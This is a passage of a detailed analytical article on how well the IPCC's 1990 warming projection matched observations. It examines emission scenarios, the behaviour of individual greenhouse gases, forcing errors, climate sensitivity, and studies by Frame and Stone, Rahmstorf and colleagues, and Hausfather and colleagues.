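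Another approach is to leave out natural fluctuations and estimate only the warming people caused. Forster and colleagues do this by using three statistical methods to find the mix of human and natural influences that best accounts for the measured temperatures. They estimate that human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C above 1850–1900 in 2025, with a range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. NASA's average for 1986–1990 was about 0.57°C on the same scale, when the two records are aligned over 2016–2025. If natural influences contributed little to that figure, people have caused roughly 0.8°C of warming since then. A full degree of human-caused warming after 1990 would require the 1990 level to have been only 0.37°C.

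The measured rise was between a sixth and a quarter less than the projected 1°C, depending on the method. At the present rate of 0.27°C per decade, human-caused warming since 1990 will reach 1°C in the early 2030s, seven or eight years later than projected.

### Frame and Stone's test at the halfway point

The best-known test of the 1990 projection is a paper that David Frame and Dáithí Stone published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012, using temperatures from 1990 to 2010. They started from the IPCC's best estimate of 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030. The Conversation reported that this implied 0.55°C by 2010, halfway through the period, and that measured warming was about 0.39°C. A second temperature record showed 0.35°C, according to Fox News' *20-Year-Old Report Successfully Predicted Warming* (2015). Measured warming was therefore 64 to 71% of the halfway figure. Halving the 2030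 estimate slightly overstates the IPCC's projection for 2010, which was about 0.50°C, because the projected curve steepens over time.

Frame and Stone nevertheless called the prediction accurate, citing natural variability, which the 1990 estimate leaves out. To find out how large this variability could be, they used control runs, simulations in which no outside influence on the climate changes. According to *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* (dana1981, 2012), they took 587 21-year segments from the control runs of 24 climate models. In 90% of the segments, temperature rose or fell by no more than about 0.19°C.

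The measured warming of 0.39°C is about twice what the simulated climate produced by itself, so natural variability alone was very unlikely to explain it. The shortfall of 0.16°C from the halfway estimate is within the margin. The press reports describe the margin as an adjustment of the prediction for natural fluctuations. According to dana1981, it was an allowance for how far the measured warming could differ from the forced warming, and no one raised the observed figure or lowered the projected one.

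If the natural changes follow a bell curve, a 90% margin of ±0.19°C means a standard deviation of about 0.115°C. If the correct forecast were 0.55°C, measured warming would be 0.39°C or less about one time in twelve, and 0.35°C or less about one time in twenty-four. With a forecast of 0.50°C, the chances rise to about one in six and one in ten. These chances are too high to rule out the best estimate, but they give it little support. The same margin around the measured 0.39°C gives a range of 0.20 to 0.58°C, or 0.10 to 0.29°C per decade. A forecast of 0.15°C per decade would have been closer to the middle of that range than the IPCC's was.

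Frame and Stone also ran a simple energy-balance model, similar to the one behind the 1990 projection, with the actual increases in greenhouse gases. They ran it again with other influences added, such as the sun and airborne particles. These runs belong with the later studies that correct for actual forcing.

Their conclusion was more modest than the headlines. In a passage that dana1981 quotes, they argued that climate scientists already knew enough in 1990 to make "credible statements" about the next couple of decades. They noted that nobody in 1990 had foreseen the Pinatubo eruption, the collapse of Soviet industry or the rise of China, and that they could not be certain the forecast was right for the right reasons. Stone told the reporter that the prediction depended mainly on the carbon dioxide already in the air, so unexpected changes in emissions had made little difference so far.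 When the IPCC cited the paper in its 2013 assessment, it correctly said that the data since 1990 were consistent with the 1990 projections and not with zero trend. The inconsistency with zero trend was the stronger result.

### Taking out El Niño, volcanoes and the sun

Penny Whetton, an Australian climate scientist who commented on Frame and Stone's paper for The Conversation, attributed the gap between 0.55 and 0.39°C to natural fluctuations. Frame and Stone had shown only that fluctuations could be large enough to explain the gap. In *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) largely answer whether fluctuations did cool the world by that much between 1990 and 2010.

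Their method relies on independent measurements of three natural influences. An index of Pacific conditions tracks El Niño, the haziness of the upper air tracks volcanic particles, and satellites measure the sun's output. In outline, a regression fits the temperature record with

T = trend + a × (El Niño index) + b × (volcanic haze) + c × (solar output) + remainder

and finds the values of a, b and c that match the data best. Subtracting those three terms leaves an adjusted record, in which the cold of 1992–93 and the spike of 1998 largely disappear. Rahmstorf and colleagues did this separately for five records, including satellite measurements of the atmosphere, and averaged the results so that nobody could accuse them of picking a favourite.

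| Period | Trend before adjustment (°C per decade) | Trend after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2006 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1990–2011 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The method's main advantage is that the adjusted trend hardly depends on the end year. In the raw data, adding five years cuts the trend by more than a quarter, mostly because of La Niña conditions and low solar activity. Over the last ten years of the record, La Niña conditions had a cooling effect of 0.09°C in the surface data, and low solar activity had one of 0.05°C.

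Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the adjusted record with the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 projections and found close agreement with the central estimates. They did not test the 1990 report, but their figures match its projection less well. The three influences lowered the 1990–2011 trend by 0.02°C per decade, or about 0.04°C in all, which is perhaps a quarter of the gap Frame and Stone found. After adjustment, warming of 0.18°C per decade was still well below the 0.25°C per decade of the 1990 best-estimate curve.

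The regression can only remove what its three indices capture, so a slow ocean change unrelated to El Niño would remain in the adjusted record. The satellite series also measure the air well above the ground, and later revisions have raised the surface trends somewhat. Even so, Whetton's explanation looks incomplete. Most of the early shortfall probably came from the forcing or the modelled response to it, rather than from chance variation in the weather.

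### Where the curves should meet

Comparing trends avoids the problem of baselines, but most people see the comparison as a chart, where the projected and measured curves have to be aligned at some point. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) charts the 1990 report's best estimate and range beside yearly temperatures and a smoothed line through them. A similar chart in the technical summary starts the projections from the observed decadal average in 1990, so the heat of that one year had little influence on the comparison.

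An early draft of the IPCC's 2013 assessment, which leaked in late 2012, contained a new version of the chart in which the curves met at the measured value for 1990 itself. Recent temperatures lay at or below the bottom of the projected ranges, and critics of the IPCC circulated the chart widely. For the final version, according to its appendix, the IPCC matched the projections from its first three reports to the average of three smoothed temperature records at 1990. This moved the projections down relative to the measurements, most of which now fell inside the projected ranges.

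Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger known for auditing climate statistics, accused the IPCC of making an embarrassing result disappear. In Climate Audit's *IPCC* (2013), he complained that outside reviewers had never seen the new chart and that he could find no justification for the shift. He also objected that the IPCC had replaced a narrow published range for the 2007 projections with individual model runs, which cover a wider area. In the comments, he allowed that a longer baseline might well make more sense than the single year 1990, but added that the IPCC had used 1990 as the reference point in its second assessment.

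In reply, dana1981 said that the draft had contained a plain mistake. 1990 had been the hottest year on record at the time, and joining a smooth curve to an unusually hot year raises the whole curve. dana1981 described the corrected baseline as 1961–1990, but that period only sets the zero line for the measurements. The 1990 projections still join the smoothed records at 1990. Richard Telford, commenting on McIntyre's post, asked whether the critics would have been equally content with a chart joined at 1989. NASA's figure for 1989 is 0.18°C lower than for 1990, a difference equal to nearly seven years of warming at the projected rate.

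McIntyre's complaint about procedure was fair, because a chart this contentious should have gone back to reviewers. But the final chart itself was better, for the same reason that the 2007 one was. The choice of baseline affects whether the observed temperature for 2010 falls within the 1990 projection. The lower edge of the projection's band in the 2013 chart, which follows Scenario D, reaches 0.28°C above 1990 by 2010. NASA's temperature for 2010 was 0.27°C above 1990 alone, just below the band, but 0.37°C above the 1988–1992 average, which puts it inside.

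Falling inside that band is a weak test, though, because the band is so wide. By 2025 it runs from 0.45°C, under Scenario D, to 1.34°C, the top of the Business-as-Usual range. The IPCC warned that the bars at its edge show the spread of scenario results and "are not error bars".

The economist Ross McKitrick, who often worked with McIntyre, argued for comparing the curves' trends, because moving the join changes whether the curves agree best early or late but not the difference between their slopes. dana1981 agreed, and cited calculations for 1990–2012 in which the observed trend was consistent with the projections from each of the IPCC's first three reports. The margins were as wide as ±0.08°C per decade, so this was again a test that many forecasts could have passed.

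### Air temperature and water temperature

Climate models usually report air temperature near the surface, over both land and sea. The measured records use air temperature over land but water temperature at sea, and in models the water warms slightly more slowly than the air above it. Even a perfect projection of air temperature should therefore show more warming than the measured records.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compare 17 old projections with five temperature records. They estimate that blending air and water temperatures in models, as the records do, lowers the warming trend for 1970–2017 by about 7%, give or take 5%. They could not correct each model's projection because the early models they examined provided no separate sea surface temperatures, so they left the comparison uncorrected and noted that this probably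 made the projected trends a little too high.

A 7% correction would lower the 1990 report's best-estimate trend for 1990–2025 from 0.27 to 0.25°C per decade, against a measured 0.24, and remove more than half of the remaining gap. But it is not clear that the correction applies. The IPCC's simple model had a single surface temperature and did not distinguish the water from the air above it, although its climate sensitivity came from larger models that did. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC was also unsure whether air over the real ocean warms faster than the water, and concluded only that the long-term difference between the two global measures is at most 10% in either direction. It is safest to treat the choice of measure as an extra uncertainty of about 0.02°C per decade, which is small compared with the gap that existed in 2012 but nearly as large as the remaining gap.

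## Which of the report's emission scenarios came closest to what happened?

Scenario B came closest in total forcing, although the world did few of the things it assumed. From 1990 to 2017, radiative forcing grew by about 0.4 watts per square metre per decade. The IPCC's figures for 1990 to 2025 average 0.61 per decade under Business-as-Usual (Scenario A), 0.39 under B, 0.34 under C and 0.31 under D.

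Carbon dioxide emissions stayed close to Business-as-Usual, methane ended up near Scenario D, and the main CFCs fell below all four scenarios, so the individual gases did not follow Scenario B. People who disagree about which scenario to test are often looking at different gases.

### Carbon dioxide emissions

The IPCC estimated that humans emitted 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, containing 7 billion tonnes of carbon. According to a later IPCC report on scenarios, about 6 billion tonnes of that carbon came from energy and industry, and most of the rest came from clearing forests. Under the Business-as-Usual scenario, annual emissions rise to roughly 11 or 12 billion tonnes of carbon by 2025.

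The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly account by an international team of scientists, puts emissions from fossil fuels and cement at about 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon in 2010, 9.5 in 2020 and 10.3 in 2024. Land clearing adds a little over 1 billion tonnes a year, with a wide margin of error. The total for 2024 was between 11 and 12 billion tonnes, about the same as in the Business-as-Usual scenario.

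Emissions rose unevenly to that level. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, heavy industry across the former Eastern bloc shrank, and the world's fossil emissions grew by only about a tenth during the 1990s. They grew by about a third in the following decade, largely because China burned much more coal. The figure for 2020 is unusually low because of the pandemic.

Emissions in the stricter scenarios are far lower. Working Group III also wrote a fifth scenario, which the climate projections did not use. Its carbon dioxide emissions fall from 6.0 billion tonnes of carbon in 1985 to 3.8 billion in 2025, according to the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*. The 2025 figure is about a third of what people now emit.

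### Concentrations, gas by gas

The IPCC published its projected concentrations mainly as curves, so the Business-as-Usual values in this table are approximations calculated from the forcing it gave for each gas in 2000 and 2025. The measured values for 2010 and 2020 are global averages from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The first three measured values for 2023 come from a Columbia University summary. Methane and CFC values are rounded.

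| Gas | 1990 | 2010: projected / measured | 2020: projected / measured | 2023: projected / measured | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 353 | 398 / 389 | 426 / 412 | 435 / 419 | between A and B |
| Methane (parts per billion) | 1,720 | 2,200 / 1,800 | 2,500 / 1,880 | 2,550 / 1,930 | D |
| Nitrous oxide (parts per billion) | 310 | 325 / 323 | 336 / 333 | 339 / 337 | between A and B |
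| CFC-11 (parts per trillion) | 280 | 430 / 240 | 480 / 220 | 490 / 220 | below D |
| CFC-12 (parts per trillion) | 484 | 730 / 530 | 840 / 500 | 870 / 490 | below D |

The carbon dioxide figures agree with those in *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* (dana1981, 2011), which were read from the scenario curves. For 2010, they were about 400 parts per million under Business-as-Usual and about 380 under the other three scenarios. The measured value was halfway between.

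Of the gases in the Business-as-Usual scenario, nitrous oxide came closest to what was projected. Much of the human contribution comes from fertilised soil, and the IPCC calculated that human emissions would have to fall by 70 to 80% to hold the gas at its 1990 level. No government seriously attempted such a cut. The concentration has risen by about 0.8 parts per billion a year since 1990, the same rate as in 1990.

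### Why CFCs fell

In the Business-as-Usual scenario, only some countries carried out the Montreal Protocol, which originally called for halving the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In June 1990, a few weeks after Working Group I agreed its summary at Windsor, governments meeting in London decided to phase out the main CFCs. In 1992 they agreed to an earlier phase-out date, and rich countries had largely stopped production by 1996. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

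This part of the scenario was therefore out of date almost as soon as the IPCC published it. Even when production stops quickly, CFCs leave the air slowly. The IPCC put their lifetimes at 65 years for CFC-11 and 130 years for CFC-12. Concentrations of CFC-11 peaked in the mid-1990s and those of CFC-12 in the early 2000s, and both have declined slowly since. If CFC-12 had kept rising at its 1990 rate of 17 parts per trillion a year, it would have reached about 1,045 parts per trillion in 2023, more than twice the measured value.

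### Why methane stopped rising for a while

Methane caused the largest error in forcing of any single gas. In 1990 the IPCC put its growth at 15 parts per billion a year, and the Business-as-Usual scenario has that rate rising to about 25. But growth had already begun to slow in the 1980s, and from about 1999 to 2006 the concentration stayed almost level at around 1,775 parts per billion.

Methane concentrations can level off without a large cut in emissions, because methane lasts only about ten years in the air. The amount removed each year is roughly the concentration divided by the lifetime, so removal increases as the concentration rises. If emissions stop growing, the concentration rises until removal equals emissions. If it was rising by 15 parts per billion a year when emissions stopped growing, it would climb by another 15 × 10 = 150 parts per billion and level off at about 1,870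 parts per billion.

The actual plateau was about 5% lower than that, so total emissions must have fallen slightly, or the air must have removed methane somewhat faster than the IPCC's figures imply. The Soviet collapse probably explains part of the difference, since it reduced coal mining, livestock herds and leaks from gas pipelines. Scientists still disagree about how much of the difference came from emissions and how much from changes in the amount of hydroxyl radical, the molecule that destroys methane.

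The IPCC estimated that cutting human methane emissions by 15 to 20% would hold the concentration at its 1990 level, so the concentration was sensitive to modest changes in emissions. Methane began rising again in 2007, and in the early 2020s it was growing at about the rate the IPCC gave for 1990. By then its concentration was more than 500 parts per billion below the Business-as-Usual scenario.

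### Why less carbon dioxide stayed in the air

Even if carbon dioxide emissions followed the Business-as-Usual scenario, the concentration rose less than projected because oceans and plants absorbed more of the gas than the IPCC's carbon-cycle models had calculated.

Each part per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere contains about 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon. Under Business-as-Usual, the concentration rises from 354 parts per million in 1990 to about 441 in 2025, which adds 184 billion tonnes of carbon. The scenario's emissions over those 35 years total roughly 320 billion tonnes, so nearly 60% of the emitted carbon stays in the air.

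From 1990 to 2023, people also emitted about 320 billion tonnes of carbon, but the carbon dioxide concentration rose only to 419 parts per million. That rise equals about 138 billion tonnes of carbon, or less than 45% of emissions. The figures for land clearing are uncertain, but even if clearing released only half as much as the Global Carbon Budget estimates, the share staying in the air would still be below 50%.

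In 1990, the IPCC knew that about half of emitted carbon dioxide remained in the atmosphere, but not how the oceans and plants divided the rest. Extra carbon dioxide can make plants grow faster and store more carbon, and the IPCC wrote that the size of this effect "remains to be quantified". Land plants and soils have since absorbed close to 30% of emissions. Some of that carbon went into forest that grew back on farmland abandoned because of the Soviet collapse.

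The IPCC had expected greenhouse gas feedbacks to push concentrations above its projections. This may still happen later in the century, but in the first three decades the land and oceans took up more carbon than the models projected, which more than offset any such effect.

### How the forcing came to grow 55% too fast

Hausfather and colleagues found that the forcing projected in the 1990 report increased 55% faster than the average of the observational estimates for 1990 to 2017. The rounded increases of 1.6 and 1.1 watts per square metre give 45%, but rounding could explain the difference. The observational estimates cover all human influences, including aerosols.

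Other forecasters of the time made similar errors. Of the 17 old projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined, eight had forcing significantly stronger or weaker than observed. In a 1988 study, James Hansen's group at NASA called the middle of its three scenarios "perhaps the most plausible". Forcing in that scenario grew 27% too fast, mainly because of methane and CFC-like gases. Its carbon dioxide was close to the measured level. In the group's highest scenario, forcing grew 97% too fast.

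To estimate roughly how much each gas contributed to the 1990 report's excess, one can keep the IPCC's 1990 formulas and replace the projected concentrations with measured ones, one gas at a time. Switching to the newer formula for carbon dioxide then shows how much the old formula contributed.

| Source of the excess, 1990–2017 | Contribution (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Methane, including the water vapour it forms in the stratosphere | +0.25 |
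| Carbon dioxide concentration too high | +0.2 |
| Older formula for carbon dioxide | +0.1 |
| CFCs and their replacements | +0.1 |
| Nitrous oxide | about 0 |
| Influences left out of the projection, such as aerosols and ozone | −0.1 to −0.2 |
| Total | about +0.5 |

The line for omitted influences is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the others. Measured greenhouse gases account for about 0.9 watts per square metre of the actual increase of 1.1, so other human influences must have added a little warming between 1990 and 2017. A drop in aerosols is a plausible cause, because Europe and North America cut their sulphur pollution sharply, and China followed in the 2010s.

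Leaving out aerosols therefore doesn't explain why the projected forcing grew too fast after 1990. If anything, the omission made the error smaller. Aerosols mattered more before 1990, when increasing pollution offset part of the greenhouse warming. Omitting them probably caused much of the half-degree by which the IPCC's model overstated the warming up to that year.

Ozone loss also added more cooling before 1990 than after. NOAA's *Radiative Forcing*, a chapter from an assessment of the ozone layer, estimates that ozone loss in the stratosphere changed the forcing by −0.1 watts per square metre between 1980 and 1990, enough to cancel more than a fifth of the +0.45 from long-lived greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol stopped the growth of CFCs and, with it, most of the additional ozone loss, so this cooling no longer increased.

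### Errors of science and human choices

The report's projection for CFCs was too high because governments later tightened a treaty, and the IPCC's chemists can't be faulted for not foreseeing that. Carbon dioxide emissions were about as high as assumed, but the report made a scientific error in calculating how much would stay in the air, so that projection was also too high.

The scenario writers misjudged methane partly because they did not foresee the end of the Soviet Union, as hardly anyone did, and partly because they had a poor idea of how much methane people were already emitting. The amount was still uncertain in 2001. A table in that year's IPCC *Working Group I* volume lists human methane emissions in 2000 as 390 million tonnes in the IPCC's main 1992 scenario, but 323 to 347 million tonnes in the scenarios that replaced it. A forecaster who starts with emissions that are too high,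 or assumes that methane leaves the air too slowly, will project too much methane even if every assumption about farming and industry is right.

The older carbon dioxide formula was another scientific error, but a mostly harmless one for temperature.

### Why the new formula hardly changes the projected warming

In 1998, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues repeated the radiation calculations behind the IPCC's carbon dioxide formula in more detail and reduced the formula's constant from 6.3 to 5.35. The IPCC's Working Group I adopted the change in 2001, which lowered the estimated forcing from any given rise in carbon dioxide by 15%. The group also lowered its estimate for nitrous oxide by 15%, raised those for CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 10 to 15%, and left the one for methane unchanged.

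One might expect 15% less forcing to produce 15% less warming. But the 1990 model took its climate sensitivity as a number of degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide, not per watt. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is then

T = S × ln(C / C₀) / ln 2

where S is the sensitivity, 2.5°C in the best estimate. The constant doesn't appear in this equation. It affects the forcing from the actual rise and the forcing from a doubling by the same proportion, so it cancels.

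The cancellation isn't exact while warming is still in progress, because the ocean's heat uptake (κ in the shortcut T ≈ F / (λ + κ)) does not depend on the carbon dioxide formula. The shortcut shows that this makes little difference. Business-as-Usual adds 2.14 watts per square metre from 1990 to 2025, 1.38 from carbon dioxide and 0.76 from the other gases. With the old formula, λ is 1.75 and κ is about 0.9, so the added warming is 2.14 / 2.65, or 0.81°C.

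The new constant lowers carbon dioxide's forcing to 1.17 and the total to 1.93. It also lowers the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 4.37 to 3.71, so λ becomes 3.71 / 2.5, or 1.48. The added warming is then 1.93 / 2.38, which is again 0.81°C, but slightly more of it now comes from gases other than carbon dioxide.

About 0.1 of the excess forcing therefore made almost no difference to the projected temperature. It does matter when comparing forcing in watts, because the 1990 projections and modern observations use different formulas. For example, dana1981 compared a Business-as-Usual forcing of about 3.5 watts per square metre in 2010, and nearly 3 in the other scenarios, with an actual value of about 2.8, which put the world below even the strictest scenario. But the newer formulas also lower the forcing for 1990, from 2.45 to about 2.2. Part of the gap therefore already existed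 in 1990, so increases since then are a better basis for comparison.

Business-as-Usual (Scenario A) looks more accurate when greenhouse gases are compared in carbon dioxide equivalents. In its overview of the 1990 assessment, the IPCC expected the gases to reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide in about 2025 under Scenario A, 2040 under B and 2050 under C. By NOAA's current method, the long-lived gases were equivalent to about 534 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2023 and should pass about 560, double the preindustrial level, around 2030. That is closer to Scenario A's date than to B's. However, NOAA's method gives a higher equivalent for 1990 than the IPCC did, so the gases needed a smaller increase after 1990 to reach a doubling.

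### The dispute over which scenario to test

Critics have often tested the headline rate of 0.3°C per decade, which belongs to the Business-as-Usual scenario. Hausfather and colleagues mention Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue, who criticised such projections in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2018. The best argument for using that scenario is that governments did little to restrain emissions of carbon dioxide, the most important greenhouse gas, and those emissions in the 2020s are about what the scenario assumed. Critics can also argue that choosing Scenario B afterwards, because its warming fits better, gives the IPCC several attempts at the same forecast.

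Defenders reply that temperature responds to total forcing, which did not follow Business-as-Usual. dana1981 was interested only in how accurately the model turned greenhouse gases into warming, not in how well the scenarios had projected those gases. Hausfather and colleagues similarly argue that climate modellers can't be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth.

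The defenders are right that Business-as-Usual is a poor test of the climate model. Its forcing grew about one and a half times as fast as the real forcing, so even a perfect model would have projected too much warming from it. But their argument about human behaviour applies only to CFCs and part of the methane, not to the carbon dioxide that the land and oceans absorbed, because estimating that uptake was part of Working Group I's job.

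dana1981 also suggested that concentrations might have been lower than in Business-as-Usual because of measures such as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. A reader pointed out below the post that carbon emissions had accelerated after Kyoto, and named the Montreal Protocol and the slowdown in methane as likelier causes. The reader's explanation fits the concentrations much better.

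Scenario B doesn't describe the real world well either, since only one of the changes it assumes, universal participation in the Montreal Protocol, happened in full. Its total forcing matches because the real world had more carbon dioxide than Scenario B and less of the other gases. The match makes B convenient for checking the climate model, but it isn't evidence that the world adopted the policies B describes.

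Business-as-Usual was the relevant scenario for a reader in 1990 who wanted to know what would happen without climate policy, and it projected somewhat too much warming. That reader might reasonably have counted the CFC treaty as part of a world without climate policy, because the treaty was primarily meant to protect the ozone layer. If so, the scenario's assumption of partial compliance with the treaty was a poor forecast of what governments would do, rather than a failure of climate science.

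### The revisions of 1992 and 1995

In a 1992 supplement, the IPCC replaced the four scenarios with six, known as IS92a to IS92f, which took account of the stronger CFC controls and the upheaval in Eastern Europe. According to doc.surf's *IPCC First Assessment Report*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the supplement concluded that new research had not changed the fundamental understanding of the greenhouse effect. The supplement's improved simulations of gradual warming still left out changes in aerosols and ozone.

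The new scenarios were meant to show a range of possible futures, but researchers mostly used the middle one, IS92a, and often called it "business-as-usual". In a review published in *Climate Change 1994*, the IPCC advised them to run climate models with the full range, according to its later report on scenarios.

The second full assessment, completed in 1995, projected about 2°C of warming from 1990 to 2100 under IS92a, using the same climate sensitivity of 2.5°C as before. This was about a third less than the best estimate of 1990. The IPCC attributed the difference mainly to lower projected emissions, particularly of carbon dioxide and CFCs, the inclusion of cooling from sulphate aerosols, and a better treatment of the carbon cycle.

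The first and third of these changes corrected errors in the 1990 projection. The aerosol change was right in principle but relied on a poor forecast of sulphur emissions, which rise for decades in IS92a. The next generation of scenarios had much lower sulphur emissions, which slightly raised the projected warming again, to between 1.9 and 2.9°C from 1990 to 2100 with the model's settings at their central estimates (C2ES, 2003).

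The revised projection of 1995 implied warming of about 0.14°C per decade for the first few decades. The measured rate since 1990 is 0.24°C per decade, so the revision was less accurate than the original projection.

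## How does the projection look when the actual forcing is used?

With the forcing that actually occurred, the 1990 report's best estimate of warming from 1990 to 2017 falls from 0.26°C per decade to between 0.18 and 0.20°C, compared with a measured 0.21°C. The projection was therefore too high because it assumed too much forcing. The climate model behind it produced about the right warming for a given amount of forcing, or slightly too little because the IPCC had chosen a climate sensitivity that now looks low.

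The best-known test of this kind is the 2020 study of 17 old projections by Hausfather and colleagues. The IPCC relied on it in its 2021 assessment, and critics have attacked both its method and its conclusion.

### How the study chose and tested projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave at least two future values of global temperature, along with the forcing behind them or, at minimum, the future carbon dioxide concentration. They found 11 such papers, containing 14 projections, the oldest from 1970. Most climate modelling from the mid-1990s onward fed into the IPCC's reports, so for the later period the study used the simple-model projections from the main text of the IPCC's first three reports, including the 1990 report. It left the 2007 report's projection out of the main analysis because ten years of data were too few to test it.

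Each test ran from the year of publication to the end of 2017, when the forcing data end, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. The forcing data are a set of 1,000 possible histories by Andrew Dessler and Piers Forster, which differ because nobody knows exactly how strong some influences were, especially aerosols. Pairing each history with each of five temperature records gave 5,000 combinations of forcing and temperature.

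The study compared each projection with these observations on warming over time and on warming per unit of forcing (the "implied TCR"). A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

| Measure | Consistent | Too high | Too low | 1990 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 17 | 4 | 3 | consistent |
| Implied TCR | 14 of 17 | 2 | 1 | consistent |

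The 1990 report's projection was consistent with observations on both measures, meaning that the data could not rule it out, but the test of warming over time was lenient. The projection's skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no change, implies that the projected trend was about 37% too high. By the same calculation, a 1981 projection by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson was only about 24% too high, yet it failed the test. It was compared with 36 years of data and the IPCC's with 27, and a longer record narrows the margin of error.

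### Implied TCR, worked through

A model's projected warming is its forcing multiplied by its warming per unit of forcing. If the 1990 report projected 1.37 times the observed warming and 1.55 times the observed forcing, its warming per unit of forcing was 1.37 / 1.55 = 0.88 times the observed value, or about 12% too low.

Implied TCR expresses the response as degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide:

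implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Hausfather and colleagues set F₂ₓ at 3.7 watts per square metre for every projection. They found ΔT / ΔF by fitting a line to temperature plotted against forcing. When both rise steadily, dividing the total change in temperature by the total change in forcing gives nearly the same answer. They left volcanoes and the sun out of ΔF because forcing can drop sharply within months of an eruption, while temperature responds later and only partly.

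The table shows the formula's results for 1990 to 2017. The warming figures come from the trends given earlier (0.26°C per decade for the best-estimate curve and 0.21°C for NASA's record). The forcing figures come from the rounded values in the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

| | Warming (°C) | Added forcing (W/m²) | Warming per W/m² (°C) | Implied TCR (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 report, best estimate | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
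| Observations | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

On these numbers, the report projected about 15% too little warming per watt of forcing. With the actual forcing of 1.1 watts, it would have projected 0.44 × 1.1 = 0.48°C of warming, or 0.18°C per decade.

NASA's current record shows more warming since 1990 than the study's figures imply, probably because of later corrections to the data. Using the current record reduces the projection's temperature overshoot from 37% to 24%. But the model's response to forcing then looks less accurate, because the real world appears to have warmed more per unit of forcing than the study's figures imply.

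The formula also slightly understates the TCR implied by the 1990 report. It uses 3.7 watts for doubled carbon dioxide, but the 1.6 watts come from the report's own formulas, which give 4.37 watts for a doubling. With the newer carbon dioxide formula, the same projected concentrations add only about 1.45 watts. The implied TCR is then 3.7 × 0.70 / 1.45 = 1.8°C, and the corrected projection is 0.20°C per decade. Depending on the temperatures and formula used, the model's response ranges from about right to a fifth too weak.

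The statistical error in NASA's trend (±0.06°C per decade) alone means the observed figure of 1.9°C could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5°C, and uncertainty in the forcing widens that range. The result is good evidence that the IPCC's model was not badly wrong, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the model was 10% too weak or 10% too strong.

### A low sensitivity and a high forcing

The 1990 best estimate used an equilibrium climate sensitivity of 2.5°C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, and Chen and colleagues give the likely range as 2.5 to 4.0°C, so the 1990 value is at the bottom of that range. A review led by Sherwood (2020) combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates, and found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C.

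Raising the sensitivity by 20%, from 2.5 to 3°C, adds only 12% to the warming projected for the first few decades by the shortcut formula T ≈ F / (λ + κ). This is because λ falls from 1.75 to 1.46 while κ stays at about 0.9.

If the IPCC had used a climate sensitivity of 3°C in 1990 and kept everything else the same, its Business-as-Usual projection for 1990 to 2017 would have been about 0.29°C per decade, exceeding NASA's record by nearly 40% instead of 24%. With both that sensitivity and the actual forcing, the projection would have been between 0.20 and 0.22°C per decade, a range that includes the measured rate. The low sensitivity the IPCC used therefore offset part of the error from its forcing.

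This wasn't pure luck, because the IPCC had chosen a low sensitivity partly to fit the modest warming of the previous century, and a model without aerosols can match that warming only if its sensitivity is low. In a 2011 post, dana1981 inferred that the best-estimate model's sensitivity of 2.5°C was probably somewhat too low, since with observed greenhouse gases the model matched the temperature record even though it left out the cooling from aerosols.

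Some of the older projections in the study depended much more on cancelling errors. In 1970 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell projected the warming to 2000 very well, but he assumed far too little forcing and far too strong a response to it. Several models of that decade assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, with no delay from the ocean, which made them too warm. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool. Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, has calculated that total forcing since 1970 grew over 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone, so an early model that matched both the observed carbon dioxide and the observed warming must have had a TCR more than 50% too high. This is a good argument against praising the 1970s models for their temperatures, but it doesn't apply to the 1990 report, which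 included the other main greenhouse gases and overestimated them.

### Hansen's Scenario B

The 1988 projections by Hansen's group are a useful comparison because their errors added up instead of cancelling. In Hansen's Scenario B (unrelated to the IPCC's Scenario B), warming between 1988 and 2017 was about 54% faster than observed, and forcing grew 27% too fast. The response per watt was therefore 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21 times the observed one, as expected from a model with a sensitivity of about 4.2°C.

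Hausfather and colleagues write that much of Scenario B's overshoot came from its forcing, and that its implied transient climate response is consistent with observations. Both statements are true, but forcing accounts for only a little over half of the overshoot. Forcing better explains the error in the 1990 report's projection, because its warming per unit of forcing was not too high.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often tested IPCC forecasts, had long objected to this sort of defence. He repeated a 2008 comment of his under the post that announced the study. It called it laughable to say that the 1988 projection and those of four successive IPCC reports had all been right, since "these predictions are not consistent with one another". Another commenter replied that a doctor who estimates the cancer risk of smoking no packs, one pack or two packs a day is not proved wrong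 when a patient smokes one and a half.

Pielke is right about the temperatures. The 1990 and 1995 reports projected very different rates of warming, so at most one can be accurate. But both used the same climate sensitivity, so they made nearly the same claim about how the climate responds to forcing, and the implied TCR tests that claim.

### Where the correction breaks down

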